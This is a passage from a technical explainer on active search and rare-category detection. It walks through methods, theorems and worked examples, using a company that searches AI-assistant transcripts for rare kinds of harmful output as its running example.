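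If the seeds are all one kind of positive, the classifier can also rank other kinds near the bottom. Attenberg and Provost tracked the positives in one collection during uncertainty sampling. The classifier improved, stalled for a long time, and then improved again when the search reached positives that the classifier had ranked as almost certainly negative. Some groups of positives never moved up the ranking, even when the classifier's overall score was very good.

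Cormack and Grossman's searches reached similar recall from very different seeds, which suggests that this bias is often modest. But when most positives are of one kind, such as fraud, overall recall can be high even if the search misses a smaller group. Cormack and Grossman suggest adding seeds to cover all aspects of a topic but did not test this, so the case for dissimilar seeds rests more on how classifiers learn than on a direct comparison.

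Randomly chosen seeds would not be varied enough. Even if the company could draw five harmful transcripts at random, there is a 66 percent chance that all five would involve fraud, which accounts for 460 of the 500 in the earlier example. It is better to find at least one seed for each kind of harm that the experts can name, and to vary the wording and conversation length within each kind. Finding kinds that nobody can name requires a different method, called rare category detection.

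Attenberg and Provost propose steering people away from positives that the classifier already recognizes. The company could do this by scoring each candidate seed before adding it and preferring confirmed positives with low scores. When Lin and colleagues asked workers to rewrite sentences, they banned any word that had already appeared more than 20 times. A similar ban could keep experts or a language model from writing the same example repeatedly.

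Varied seeds make a search less likely to start in only one part of the class, but it can still narrow to one part later, which requires separate remedies. The company should also keep its seeds out of any sample it uses for measurement. Levonian and colleagues found that early searches could make a classifier look better than it was, because the labeled examples no longer resembled the pool.

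## Discovering kinds of positives nobody has named

People can't write a seed for a kind of harm they haven't thought of. Suppose the company knows about fraud but has overlooked the other four kinds of harm, which have ten transcripts each. If it labeled transcripts at random, it would need about 183,000 labels on average to see one example of each.

Rare category detection tries to do this with far fewer labels. *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) considers a pool in which one class is much larger than all the others. The expert does not need a list of the classes. In Vatturi and Wong (2009), the expert either assigns each selected item to an existing category or declares a new one.

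### Rare groups and outliers

Outlier detection is a different problem because it looks for items that are unlike everything else. He and Carbonell point out that members of a rare category are often similar enough to form a compact cluster, while outliers are typically scattered. For example, a transcript garbled by a logging error is an outlier, whereas ten transcripts in which the model helps users forge medical records are a rare category, even if each looks fairly ordinary by itself.

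Most strange items are of no interest. In *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, Pelleg and Moore (2004) give the example of an astronomer with a large set of sky images. Current theories explain 99.9 percent of the objects. Of the rest, 99 percent are strange for dull reasons, such as sensor faults. Only 0.001 percent of all the objects are worth studying, the same share as each of the four small kinds of harm. Some of the dull objects, such as satellite trails, also form compact groups. A search for compact groups will therefore find many that do not matter, and the expert has to label items from them to rule them out.

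### The mixture-model method

Pelleg and Moore start from a mixture model, which treats the pool as a blend of several groups called components. Component c has a share of the pool, w_c, and a density, f_c(x), which is high where its items are common. The density of the whole pool at x is Σ w_c f_c(x). Fitting the model also estimates how strongly each item belongs to each component. After an expert labels an item, the method fixes that item's membership to match the label and refits the model.

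Labeling the items with the lowest overall density can fail to find a new class. Pelleg and Moore show this on a drawing with 2,000 points in the shape of an X and another 100 in a small circle. The rule picks the tips of the X. The points in the circle have a fairly ordinary density compared with the whole pool, so the expert would have to label all the extreme points before reaching them. Uncertainty sampling also fails, because it picks points between components the model already has. In a simulation, uncertainty sampling discovered classes more slowly than random labeling.

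Their own method, called interleave, judges each item only against the component it belongs to:

1. Fit the mixture model to the labeled and unlabeled items.
2. Assign each item to the component it belongs to most strongly.
3. Rank the items in each component from worst fit to best, ignoring the component's share w_c.
4. Take the worst-fitting items from each list in turn. One extra component, with the same density everywhere, represents background noise and supplies 20 items for every one from the others.
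5. Have the expert label these items, and repeat.

In step 3, an item that got most of its density from a large component can be one of that component's worst fits, which is how small groups come to the expert's attention.

Pelleg and Moore tried the method on 1.4 million sky objects with 26 measurements each. The smallest class had 24 objects, and the expert would have seen one of them within 250 labels, compared with an average of about 58,000 for random labeling. This pool is similar to the transcript pool in size and rarity, but its classes described the objects' shape and size, which the measurements probably captured well. No standard measurement of a transcript captures harm as directly. The method also has no theoretical guarantee, and on one noisy data set random labeling seemed better in the long run.

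### Looking for sharp changes in density

He and Carbonell do without a model of the groups. They assume that the density of ordinary items changes gradually, so a sudden jump suggests a rare group. The version for one rare class needs an estimate of p, the class's share of a pool of n items:

1. Set K = np, the expected number of rare items. Find each item's distance to its K-th nearest neighbor, and let r′ be the smallest of these distances.
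2. For each item i, count the items within distance r′. Call this count nᵢ.
3. Start with t = 1. Give each unlabeled item the score sᵢ = max(nᵢ − nⱼ), where j ranges over all items within distance t·r′ of item i.
4. Have the expert label the item with the highest score.
5. If it belongs to the rare class, stop. Otherwise, increase t by 1 and go back to step 3.

Suppose all 500 harmful transcripts formed one compact group, so that K = 500. A transcript in the group might have 480 others within r′, while one just outside has 120, giving a score of 360. In a dense but ordinary part of the pool, a transcript with 490 neighbors might be next to one with 460, giving a score of 30. This algorithm would choose the harmful transcript, whereas a rule based on density alone would choose the ordinary one.

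Using the smallest distance in step 1 keeps r′ from being much larger than the group, since a large r′ would make the group hard to distinguish from its surroundings. Widening the comparison in step 5 helps because an item deep inside the group may at first have only other members nearby. A larger t lets the algorithm compare that item with items outside the group.

Step 1 also makes the algorithm sensitive to near-duplicates. If 501 users typed the same greeting and got the same reply, r′ would be close to zero, and so would the counts around the harmful transcripts. This is another reason to merge near-duplicates before the search.

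The version for several rare classes takes a share for each class and calculates a separate K and r′. For the transcripts, K would be 460 for fraud and 10 for each of the other kinds. The algorithm begins with the smallest r′, which belongs to the rarest class, and moves to the next once it has found that class. If it finds a different new class first, it crosses that class off the list. It also skips every item within a certain distance of one the expert has labeled, so it doesn't keep returning to the same group. It stops when it has found every class, so the searcher has to know how many there are.

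### What the theorem guarantees

He and Carbonell prove a guarantee for the version with one rare class. It rests on the following assumptions, where d is the number of dimensions:

- The rare class is spread evenly inside a ball of radius r. Ordinary items also occur throughout the ball, and their density has an upper limit everywhere.
- Some item inside the ball lies within a distance α of some item more than 2r from the center.
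- The density of ordinary items is smooth. Between two points, it changes by at most β times their distance divided by α. The limit on β is at most p/2^(d+1) times the density that the rare class adds inside its ball.
- The pool is large enough. Among other conditions, n must be at least ln(3/δ)/(2p²), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then labels an item with at least a one-third chance of belonging to the rare class after a limited number of rounds, and keeps choosing such items for many more rounds. The proof shows that these items come from the ball of radius 2r around the group's center. Rare items in that ball make up a share p of the whole pool, and ordinary items in it make up less than 2p, so at least p/(p + 2p) = 1/3 of the items in the ball are rare.

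If ten items were drawn independently at random from the ball and labeled, all ten would miss the rare class less than 2 percent of the time. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this bound, because the one-third figure applies to a random item in the ball and the algorithm doesn't choose items at random.

The transcript pool is too small for the guarantee. With p = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05, the size condition gives

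ln(60) / (2 × 0.0005²) ≈ 8.2 million items.

For a kind of harm with only ten transcripts, the same formula gives about 20 billion. Another size condition grows at least as fast as 1/p⁸. At p = 0.0005, it requires more than 10²⁷ items even without the factors that grow with the number of dimensions, so no real pool could meet it. The theorem does not cover He and Carbonell's own experiments either. It gives a reason to look for jumps in density, but the evidence that this works on real data must come from those experiments.

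### How many labels it takes in practice

The table shows how many labels each method needed to find every class in two data sets. Abalone contains measurements of shellfish, and Shuttle contains readings from a spacecraft.

| Data set | Items | Classes | Smallest class | Random labeling | Mixture model | He and Carbonell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | 20 | 0.34% | 483 | 280 | 125 |
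| Shuttle (sample) | 4,515 | 7 | 0.13% | 512 | 140 | 87 |

He and Carbonell's algorithm needed the fewest labels on both, but it had the advantage of receiving the true share of every rare class, while the mixture model received only the number of classes. The mixture model's results also depend on how it is set up. On the Abalone data set, Pelleg and Moore found that random labeling did better than the mixture model in the long run, but in He and Carbonell's test the mixture model clearly beat random labeling.

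The mixture model can fail badly when groups overlap. He and Carbonell drew four small classes in the shape of letters and placed them among 3,000 ordinary points. To find all four, their algorithm needed 5 labels, random labeling needed 83, and the mixture model needed 1,190. A likely reason is that the mixture model's large components also accounted for some of the letters.

### When nobody knows the class shares

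A company looking for unnamed kinds of harm cannot know how common they are. He and Carbonell tested their method with wrong estimates of how common each class was, but those estimates were off by at most 20 percent. On the Abalone dataset, the method needed one extra label when the estimates were 10 percent too low. An estimate for an unnamed kind of harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

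Guessing K too high is probably worse than guessing too low. If the company sets K to 100 for a group of ten, the group can add at most ten to counts of up to about 100, and ordinary variation in the counts may hide that increase. If it sets K to 10 for a group of 100, the algorithm can still detect the densest part of the group. The company could also run the search with several values of K, such as 10, 30 and 100, and divide its labels among the runs.

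Other methods don't need the shares. Vatturi and Wong use mean shift, which moves each point repeatedly toward the average of its neighbors until it reaches a peak in density. Points that end at the same peak form a cluster. Repeating this with larger and larger neighborhoods merges small clusters into bigger ones, which produces a hierarchy. A small cluster that stays separate through many of these steps is a good candidate for a label, whatever its share of the pool. *Semisupervised Prior Free Rare Category Detection With Mixed Criteria* also uses a hierarchy of density-based clusters and improves it with the expert's labels.

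*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) uses a hierarchy for a different purpose, to train a classifier. The method labels random items from large clusters, splits clusters that turn out to be mixed, and gives each remaining cluster its most common label. This saves labels when clusters are nearly pure, but it can easily overlook a rare kind. If ten harmful transcripts sit in a cluster of 1,000, 20 random labels have only an 18 percent chance of including one, so the cluster will probably look harmless.

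### Density in high-dimensional embeddings

The real data sets used by He and Carbonell had seven and nine measurements per item, and Pelleg and Moore's had at most 33. A text embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes density much harder to estimate. In nine dimensions, the radius of a ball must grow by 29 percent for it to contain ten times as many evenly spread items. In 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, it must grow by only 0.3 percent, so a tiny error in a distance can affect a density estimate more than a real difference in density does.

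Real embeddings are less extreme than this, because texts occupy only a small part of the space. The company can also compress them. In *A Unifying Theory of Active Discovery and Learning* (2012), Hospedales, Gong and Xiang reduced a set of face photographs to 32 features each by keeping the directions in which the photographs varied most. But ten transcripts add almost nothing to the variation among a million, so this compression may discard the direction that sets them apart.

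Whether a group is compact also depends on what the embedding measures. If the embedding mainly reflects topic, ten transcripts in which the model gives the same kind of dangerous advice about ten different hobbies will lie far apart, and no density method will group them.

### Combining discovery with classification

Once the company finds a new kind of harm, it will usually want a classifier to find more of it. The simplest plan is to use some labels for discovery and the rest for training, but nobody knows in advance how many labels it will take to discover every kind.

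The method in *Finding Rare Classes* (2011) adapts as it collects labels, as Xiang, Hospedales and colleagues (2012) explain in *Active discovery and classification with applications on activity modelling*. Before each label, it chooses at random between a discovery rule, which favors unlikely items, and uncertainty sampling. It raises the odds of choosing a rule again if that rule has just revealed a new class or improved the classifier. It can also switch to a different type of classifier once it has more labels. Xiang and colleagues call the scheme "fairly heuristic".

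Hospedales and colleagues replace the two rules with one calculation. They allow for the possibility that an item belongs to a class nobody has seen. For item x, each known class y gets the weight

n_y · p(x | y),

where n_y is the number of labeled items in the class and p(x | y) is the density of the class at x. A new class gets the weight α · p(x), where p(x) is the density of the whole pool and α is a number that the method learns from the data. (It has nothing to do with the distance α in the theorem.) Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability.

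Suppose the experts have labeled 95 harmless transcripts and five fraud transcripts, and α is 2. The next transcript has a density of 0.001 under the harmless class, 0.0001 under fraud and 0.1 in the whole pool. The weights are 0.095, 0.0005 and 0.2, so the transcript has a 68 percent chance of belonging to a new class. The chance is high because the pool contains many similar transcripts and the experts have labeled hardly any of them.

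Hospedales and colleagues compare two ways to use these probabilities. An earlier rule, pWrong, selects the item the classifier is most likely to get wrong, either because it lies between known classes or because it may belong to a new one. Their rule, DPEA, estimates how much each label would improve the classifier's accuracy on the whole pool. It ranks items in a large unexplored group above a single strange item, because labeling one member of the group can help classify many others.

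They tested both on 15 data sets. Two scores out of 100 measure how quickly a method discovers classes and how quickly its classifier becomes accurate. On the 13 data sets that every method completed, pWrong averages 91 for discovery and 51 for classification, DPEA 89 and 55, and the adaptive method 86 and 49. He and Carbonell's algorithm averages 85 for discovery, but this was not a full test of it because it chose only the first third of the labels before uncertainty sampling took over.

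Different rules were therefore best for discovery and for classification. A company that only wants a list of the ways its model fails would do better with a rule like pWrong. DPEA is also weak on very small kinds, because correctly classifying ten more transcripts out of a million barely changes accuracy.

Neither rule did well on the two large image collections, which had 330 and 397 classes. The best discovery scores there were 59 and 56, even with 1,000 labels. A large pool of transcripts may well have more classes than either collection if each narrow topic counts as one.

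### Category discovery with modern embeddings

Much of the recent work on unseen classes is called *category discovery*. He, Liu and Han (2025) survey it in *Category Discovery* and distinguish two main settings. In *novel category discovery*, all the unlabeled items belong to new classes. In *generalized category discovery*, some belong to known classes and others to new ones, as the transcripts would. In both settings, a model learns from labeled examples of the known classes and then sorts the entire unlabeled pool into groups.

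Rare category detection can start without any labels, and it selects items for an expert to review. Generalized category discovery needs labeled examples from the start and usually collects no more. It also aims for accuracy across the whole pool, which misplacing ten transcripts hardly affects. The company could still use it by having experts read a few transcripts from each new group. That would work for a kind of harm with thousands of transcripts, but a kind with ten could easily be lost in a larger group.

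Many methods in the survey by He and colleagues still assume that the user knows how many new classes there are, and the survey lists estimating that number as an open challenge. Most of the methods it covers were built for images, although some newer work deals with other kinds of data or with classes of very unequal size.

These methods improve on the older ones by changing the embedding. *Contrastive Mean-Shift Learning for Generalized Category Discovery* (2024) builds mean shift into the training of an image embedding, so that similar images gather more tightly. Such embeddings might also help rare category detection, since density methods can only find compact groups.

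The company could also change what the distances measure by having a language model write one sentence about what the assistant did in each transcript, such as "explained how to alter a medical record". Embedding and clustering these sentences instead of the transcripts would remove much of the variation in topic and style. But a vague description could leave out the harm, and cluster size would still be a problem. If the company sorted a million descriptions into 1,000 clusters, a kind with ten transcripts would make up about 1 percent of an average cluster, and an expert who read five transcripts from it would probably miss all ten.

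### Finding new kinds of harm rather than new topics

Most small, compact groups in a pool of transcripts will be harmless, such as a few users asking about the same obscure board game. If there were 10,000 such groups, labeling each one once would take twice the company's budget, so it makes sense to narrow the pool before looking for groups.

The loose judge filter described earlier would leave about 50,500 transcripts. If it kept all ten transcripts of a rare kind of harm, their share would rise from 0.001 to 0.02 percent. Even random labeling would then find the first one after about 4,600 labels on average, instead of 91,000. But a judge whose instructions list the known kinds of harm may discard transcripts of unnamed kinds, so the instructions should describe harm in general terms.

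In *Continual Rare-Class Recognition with Emerging Novel Subclasses*, Nguyen, Wang and Akoglu (2019) build a similar filter from labeled documents. They train one specialized classifier for each known kind of positive and a general classifier for positives of any kind. A training penalty discourages the general classifier from using the same features as the specialized ones. If the general classifier accepts a new document and all the specialized ones reject it, the document is treated as an example of a new kind of positive.

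A search can find unnamed kinds of positives only if different kinds have something in common. In a collection of documents about risks to companies, words such as "malware" marked one kind of risk, while "fraud" and "breach" marked risk in general. A set of these general words covered 98.6 percent of the risky documents. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose the words using documents from all 15 kinds, so the figure doesn't show how well such words would cover a kind missing from those documents.

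Silcock and Löwe tested more directly whether selection methods find missing kinds of positives. They set positives to about 1 percent of two text collections, left known subgroups out of the initial labels, and measured how much of those subgroups each method later found. In news articles, almost every method found the missing subgroup. In hate speech, methods based on uncertainty found less of the missing subgroups than random labeling did. The exception was discriminative active learning, which looks for items that are easy to tell apart from those already labeled. It found 55 percent of the missing subgroups with no significant loss in F1 score.

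Positives were far more common in this test than in the transcript pool, so the company should expect worse results. Silcock and Löwe also found that overall scores did not show these differences between methods.

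## The best possible search under a fixed budget

Once the company has a few positives and a classifier that estimates each transcript's probability of being positive, it has to decide which transcript to label next. The greedy policy picks the one most likely to be positive. But a less likely one can be a better choice if its label would help the company find many more positives later. Garnett and colleagues derive the policy that finds the most positives on average with a fixed number of labels. Computing it exactly is far too slow for a real pool, so it mainly serves as a standard for practical policies to approximate.

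### Working backwards from the last label

The derivation starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Here the utility is the score from earlier, u(D) = Σ yᵢ, the number of positives among the labels D. At every step, the optimal policy picks the item that leads to the highest expected utility at the end of the search.

With one label left, the choice is easy. Labeling item x gives an expected final count of

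u(D) + Pr(y = 1 | x, D).

For the last label, the company should pick the item most likely to be positive, because it keeps the u(D) positives it already has whichever item it picks. The greedy policy is optimal here because the answer can't improve any later choice.

With two labels left, the company can use the first answer to choose the second item. To score a candidate, it supposes the candidate is positive, updates all the other probabilities, and notes the highest one. It then does the same supposing the candidate is negative. The average of these two highest probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, is the expected gain from the last label. The candidate's score is its own probability plus this average.

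The same reasoning works for any number of labels. Let V_k(x | D) be the expected number of further positives if k labels remain, the company labels x next, and it makes every later choice optimally. Then

V_1(x | D) = Pr(y = 1 | x, D),

V_k(x | D) = Pr(y = 1 | x, D) + E_y[max V_(k−1)(x′ | D, x, y)].

The maximum is over all items x′ that are still unlabeled, and E_y averages over the two possible labels of x. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a choice in terms of the value of the best choice after it.

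The first term is the immediate gain, which can't exceed 1, and the second is the expected future gain, which can be as large as k − 1. With 5,000 labels left, a transcript's effect on the other 4,999 choices can matter far more than its own label. This effect shrinks as the budget runs out, so the policy moves from exploring to collecting without a separate setting for how much to explore.

### A three-item example

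Garnett and colleagues illustrate the difference from the greedy policy with a pool of three items. Two of them are linked, so they are either both positive or both negative. Suppose the chance that both are positive is 0.3. The third item is independent of the others and has a 0.5 chance of being positive. The searcher can label two items.

The greedy policy labels the independent item first and then has to label one of the linked items, whose probability has not changed. It finds 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 positives on average.

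If the searcher starts with a linked item instead, there are two possibilities:

- With probability 0.3 the item is positive. The other linked item is then certain to be positive, so the searcher labels it and finishes with two positives.
- With probability 0.7 the item is negative. The searcher skips the other linked item and labels the independent one, which gives 0.5 positives on average.

The expected total is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the linked items are positive with probability ε and the independent item with probability δ, the advantage over the greedy policy is ε(1 − δ), or 0.15 here. The advantage is positive for any ε > 0, as long as δ < 1.

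The result depends on the number of labels. With one label, the searcher should label the independent item. With three, it can label the whole pool, so the order makes no difference.

A larger example shows the role of the budget more clearly. Suppose the company has many unrelated transcripts, each with a 30 percent chance of being harmful. It also has a large group of transcripts of an unfamiliar type. There is a 10 percent chance that all of the transcripts in this group are harmful, and otherwise all are harmless. The company can ignore the group, or label one transcript from it first and continue with the group only if that transcript is harmful. The table shows the expected number of positives.

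| Labels left | Ignore the group | Test the group first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.43 |

The company should test the group if it has at least four labels left. It loses 0.3 expected positives if the answer is negative, but if the answer is positive, every remaining label is certain to find a positive.

### The independent case

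Looking ahead helps only if one item's label provides information about others. If the transcripts' labels were all independent, the company's best strategy would be to label the 5,000 transcripts most likely to be positive, in any order.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved an earlier search problem in which the items are independent but the choice is still not obvious. An agent looking for the best of several sources can pay a fee to learn each one's reward. The solution gives each source a *reservation price* z, the value at which the expected improvement over z equals the fee. The agent examines sources in descending order of reservation price and stops when it has found a reward higher than all the remaining reservation prices.

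For example, if each source costs 10 to examine, one with a 50 percent chance of yielding 100 has a reservation price of 80, because 0.5 × (100 − 80) = 10. A source with a 10 percent chance of yielding 200 has a reservation price of 100. The agent should examine the second source first, although its expected reward is only 20, compared with 50 for the other.

This rule does not carry over to active search, which counts every positive instead of keeping only the best reward. Garnett and colleagues cite Weitzman's problem as a predecessor and study the case where items are related.

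### Why a short lookahead can fail badly

A simple way to approximate the optimal policy is to choose each point as if only a few labels remained. A policy with a lookahead of ℓ uses the score V_ℓ at every step, even if thousands of labels are left. The greedy policy has a lookahead of one. In the table above, a policy with a lookahead of three would ignore the group even with 5,000 labels left, because it would always compare 0.90 with 0.84.

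Garnett and colleagues prove that a shorter lookahead can perform arbitrarily worse than a longer one. For any two different lookahead lengths and any multiple, such as ten or a thousand, there are pools in which the longer lookahead finds that many times as many positives on average.

The proof uses groups of items that share one label. The following pool is an example for lookaheads of one and two, with a budget of 5,000 labels:

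- It has 5,000 independent items, each with a 1 percent chance of being positive.
- It also has 5,000 groups of 5,000 items. Each group has a 0.6 percent chance of being entirely positive and is otherwise entirely negative.

The greedy policy labels the independent items, because 1 percent is more than 0.6 percent, and finds 50 positives on average. With a lookahead of two, an untested group scores 2 × 0.006 + 0.994 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0219, compared with 0.02 for an independent item, so the policy tests one group after another. It takes about 167 tests on average to find a positive group, then uses the rest of its labels there. Its expected total is about 4,830 positives, nearly 100 times the greedy total. Smaller probabilities and a larger budget can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

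For a longer lookahead ℓ, the proof replaces the independent items with groups of ℓ items. A policy that plans only ℓ labels ahead cannot benefit from more than ℓ items in a group, so it chooses the small groups, which are slightly more likely to be positive. A policy that plans more than ℓ labels ahead would run out of items in a small group, so it can prefer the large ones.

The theorem proves that a short lookahead can be disastrous, but the differences on real data are much smaller. Garnett and colleagues searched 38,079 computer science papers for the 2,198 from one conference, starting from one known example and using 500 labels. Over ten searches, the greedy policy, which has a lookahead of one, found 167 papers on average, compared with 180 for a lookahead of two and 187 for a lookahead of three. Random labeling would have found about 29, so in this pool the greedy policy got most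 of the improvement over random labeling.

### The cost of looking further ahead

To calculate V_k exactly, the searcher has to consider every item, both of its possible labels, every item that could come next, and so on. For a pool of n items and a lookahead of ℓ, the work grows in proportion to (2n)^ℓ. In the transcript pool, this is about 4 trillion cases for a lookahead of two and 8 × 10¹⁸ for a lookahead of three. For the full budget of 5,000 labels, the number of cases has more than 31,000 digits.

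Garnett and colleagues reduce the work by discarding items that cannot be the best choice:

1. Take the item with the highest probability and calculate its score for the chosen lookahead. The best choice must score at least this much.
2. For every other item, calculate a ceiling on its score. This is much cheaper because it depends only on the item's current probability π.
3. Discard every item whose ceiling is below the score from step 1.

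For a lookahead of two, the ceiling is

π(1 + p₁) + (1 − π)p₀,

where p₀ is the highest probability that any item could have without a further positive label, and p₁ is the highest it could have after one. For longer lookaheads, the same calculation repeats for each additional label. If p₀ is 0.60 and p₁ is 0.80, the ceiling is 0.60 + 1.20π. If the likeliest item scores 1.15, the searcher can discard every item with a probability below about 0.46. This removes almost the whole pool when a few items stand out, but nothing when all items look equally likely.

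The ceiling is valid only if the classifier meets two conditions. A negative label must never raise another item's probability, and there must be a known limit on how far a given number of positive labels can raise one. Garnett and colleagues use a nearest-neighbor classifier that meets both. It looks at the 50 items most similar to x and sets

Pr(y = 1 | x, D) = (0.1 + positive neighbors) / (1 + labeled neighbors).

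Many other classifiers fail the first condition. In logistic regression, for example, a negative label can reduce the weight of one feature and so raise the probability of items that lack it.

The table shows the average time to choose a single paper in the conference search.

| Lookahead | Without discarding | With discarding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| 3 | About 146 days | 15 seconds |
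| 4 | About 30,500 years | 745 seconds |

The savings are large, but each additional label of lookahead still multiplied the time by 50 or more. At 745 seconds per choice, a search with 5,000 labels would take 43 days, and the transcript pool is 26 times as large as this one. Practical policies therefore approximate the future gain instead of calculating it exactly. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) takes this approach, starting from the same optimal policy.

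### No fast policy is always close to the best

A policy runs in *polynomial time* if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the pool size, such as n² or n¹⁰. Any policy with a fixed lookahead does. The lookahead theorem shows that such policies can do badly, but it does not settle whether some other polynomial-time policy could always come close to the optimum.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) prove in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee any fixed fraction, however small, of the optimal policy's expected positives in every pool. They measure computing time by the number of queries a policy makes to its probability model. Each query returns the probability that an item is positive, given a set of labels for other items. Those labels may be hypothetical, but a query can't include more hypothetical labels than the policy's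 budget allows. The optimal policy uses the same kind of query, with no limit on the number.

The proof hides a large group of positives, the treasure, and a set of items that encodes its location, the map. Jiang (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, gives the construction in full for pools of different sizes. One of these pools has 2³² items, about 4.3 billion, and a budget of 256 labels:

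- The possible treasures are 65,536 groups of 256 items. All the items in a group share one label, and exactly one group is positive.
- The map consists of 128 items whose labels together give the number of the positive group.
- The remaining items, almost 4.3 billion, are decoys that are independent of everything else.

Map items and decoys look identical at first, because each has a 29.3 percent chance of being positive.

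The map has 16 blocks of eight items, and each block encodes one binary digit of the group's number. The eight items form four pairs. A pair is "on" if at least one of its items is positive, which happens with probability one half. The digit is 1 if an odd number of pairs are on and 0 otherwise. If only three pairs are known, the digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the fourth pair is equally likely to be on or off. Labels on the map therefore give no information about the treasure until they determine the state of all four pairs in one block.

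A policy with unlimited computing time can find the map before using any labels. It takes each set of four isolated items, about 10³⁷ sets in all, supposes that the four are positive, and checks whether this changes the probability of some item in a possible treasure group. The probability changes only when the four items come from the four pairs of one block, so these checks identify the map. The policy then uses 128 labels to read the map and 128 to collect treasure. Including the positives in the map itself, it finds about 165 positives on average.

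A fast policy has almost no chance of finding the map. Even if every question includes hypothetical labels for 256 items, the chance that a question covers four map items is less than one in 10²¹. The policy's best alternative is to label decoys, which yields about 75 positives. Spending the whole budget on guessing which group holds the treasure yields about half a positive on average.

As pools of this kind grow, the decoys' probability and the fast policy's share of the optimal total both fall toward zero. The number of questions needed to find the map grows faster than any fixed power of the pool size, so a faster computer does not remove the problem.

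But the gap grows very slowly, reaching only a factor of about 2.2 in the pool of 4.3 billion items. A tenfold gap would require more than 10¹⁰⁰ items in Jiang's construction, because in any smaller pool a fast policy gets at least a tenth of the highest possible total from the decoys alone. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) uses a version in which the gap grows faster, but a tenfold gap still requires a pool of roughly 280 trillion items and a budget of about 8,000 labels.

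The problem is hard because labels can become more valuable as a search goes on. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) studies problems in which the expected gain from a choice never rises as the searcher learns more. The greedy policy has strong guarantees for many such problems. Active search lacks this property because, in the three-item example, a positive label on one linked item raises the expected gain from the other from 0.3 to 1. The paper also proves a similar hardness result for problems without the property. Its proof also uses a hidden treasure, but with many fake maps and a puzzle that identifies the real one.

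A second source of labels does not remove the difficulty either. Nguyen and colleagues consider a second labeler that never makes a mistake and returns k labels for each expert label. This multiplies the budget by at most k + 1, so a fast policy would still have no guarantee unless k grew exponentially with the original budget.

### What the theorem means for ordinary data

The theorem is about the worst possible pool, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the pools in the proof as adversarial. A real log is unlikely to encode the location of the fraud transcripts in the labels of 128 unrelated ones. Real pools are easier because similar transcripts often have similar labels, which a search can use without deciphering a code. The theorem therefore gives the company no reason to expect a practical policy to do badly on its transcripts, and no estimate of how many positives such a policy would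 miss.

No fast policy can guarantee coming within, say, 20 percent of the optimum on every pool. A guarantee for a fast policy has to assume something about how the positives are arranged. Jiang and colleagues leave open which assumptions would be enough, and argue that without them there is little point in asking for more than good experimental results. For the company, evidence from pools similar to its own is more useful than a worst-case guarantee.

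### What the optimal policy assumes

The derivation assumes that the probabilities are correct, including how each label would change them. If they are wrong, the "optimal" policy can do worse than the greedy one. Suppose the two linked items in the three-item example are in fact independent, each with a 0.3 chance of being positive, but the model still treats them as linked. The policy starts with one of them. If it is positive, the policy wrongly treats the other as certain. If it is negative, the policy moves to the third item. The expected total is

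0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.74,

compared with 0.80 for the greedy policy. Planning ahead makes more use of the model, so it also gives the model's mistakes more influence.

Such mistakes are easy to make when positives are rare. The nearest-neighbor formula gives a probability of 0.1 to any item with no labeled neighbors. That is about twice the true share of positives in the conference search but 200 times the prevalence in the transcript pool. With this setting, the company's search would greatly overestimate the chance of finding positives in unexplored parts of the pool. Underestimating is just as harmful, because the search won't explore an unfamiliar kind of harm if the model gives it almost no chance.

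The policy also assumes that every label is correct. If an expert mistakenly rejects the first of two linked positives, the policy treats the other as negative too and never returns to it. The multifidelity method described earlier allows for errors by a cheaper labeler, but it still assumes that the expert's answers are correct.

Every positive counts equally in u(D), so the tenth transcript from a familiar fraud scheme is worth as much as the first example of a new kind of harm. Nguyen and Garnett instead give each additional positive of the same kind less value, and prove that the hardness theorem still holds.

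Finally, the searcher has to know the number of labels in advance, and each label has to cost the same. If the company in the earlier table plans for ten labels and tests the unfamiliar group, but loses its experts after three labels, it finds 0.84 positives on average instead of 0.90. A company that searches until it has a set number of positives has a different problem, which is to use as few labels as possible. Jiang proves that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee an expected number of labels within a constant factor of the optimum for this problem either.

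## Search policies that can be computed

Efficient nonmyopic search (ENS) approximates the optimal policy with little enough computation to use on large pools. It is "nonmyopic" because it plans for the whole remaining budget instead of the next few labels. Jiang and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as the hardness theorem. ENS scores each item as if the searcher would learn that item's label and then have to choose all the remaining items to label at once. Nothing learned later could affect that choice, so the searcher should pick the items most likely to be positive, and the expected number of positives among them is the sum of their probabilities.

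With k labels left, the score of item x is

Pr(y = 1 | x, D) + E_y[sum of the k − 1 highest remaining probabilities once x has label y].

The multifidelity policy described earlier adds a noisy labeler to this calculation.

### A worked example

Suppose one isolated transcript has a 0.5 chance of being harmful. Ten linked transcripts have a 0.2 chance of all being harmful and are otherwise all harmless. Many other unrelated transcripts each have a 0.1 chance of being harmful. The company can label five more transcripts.

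- **The isolated transcript** tells the company nothing about the others, so the next four labels would go to linked transcripts at 0.2 each. Its score is 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.30.
- **A linked transcript** makes four more positives certain if it is harmful. If it is harmless, the company labels the isolated transcript and three background ones. The score is 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (0.5 + 3 × 0.1) = 1.64.
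- **A background transcript** scores 0.1 + 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.20.

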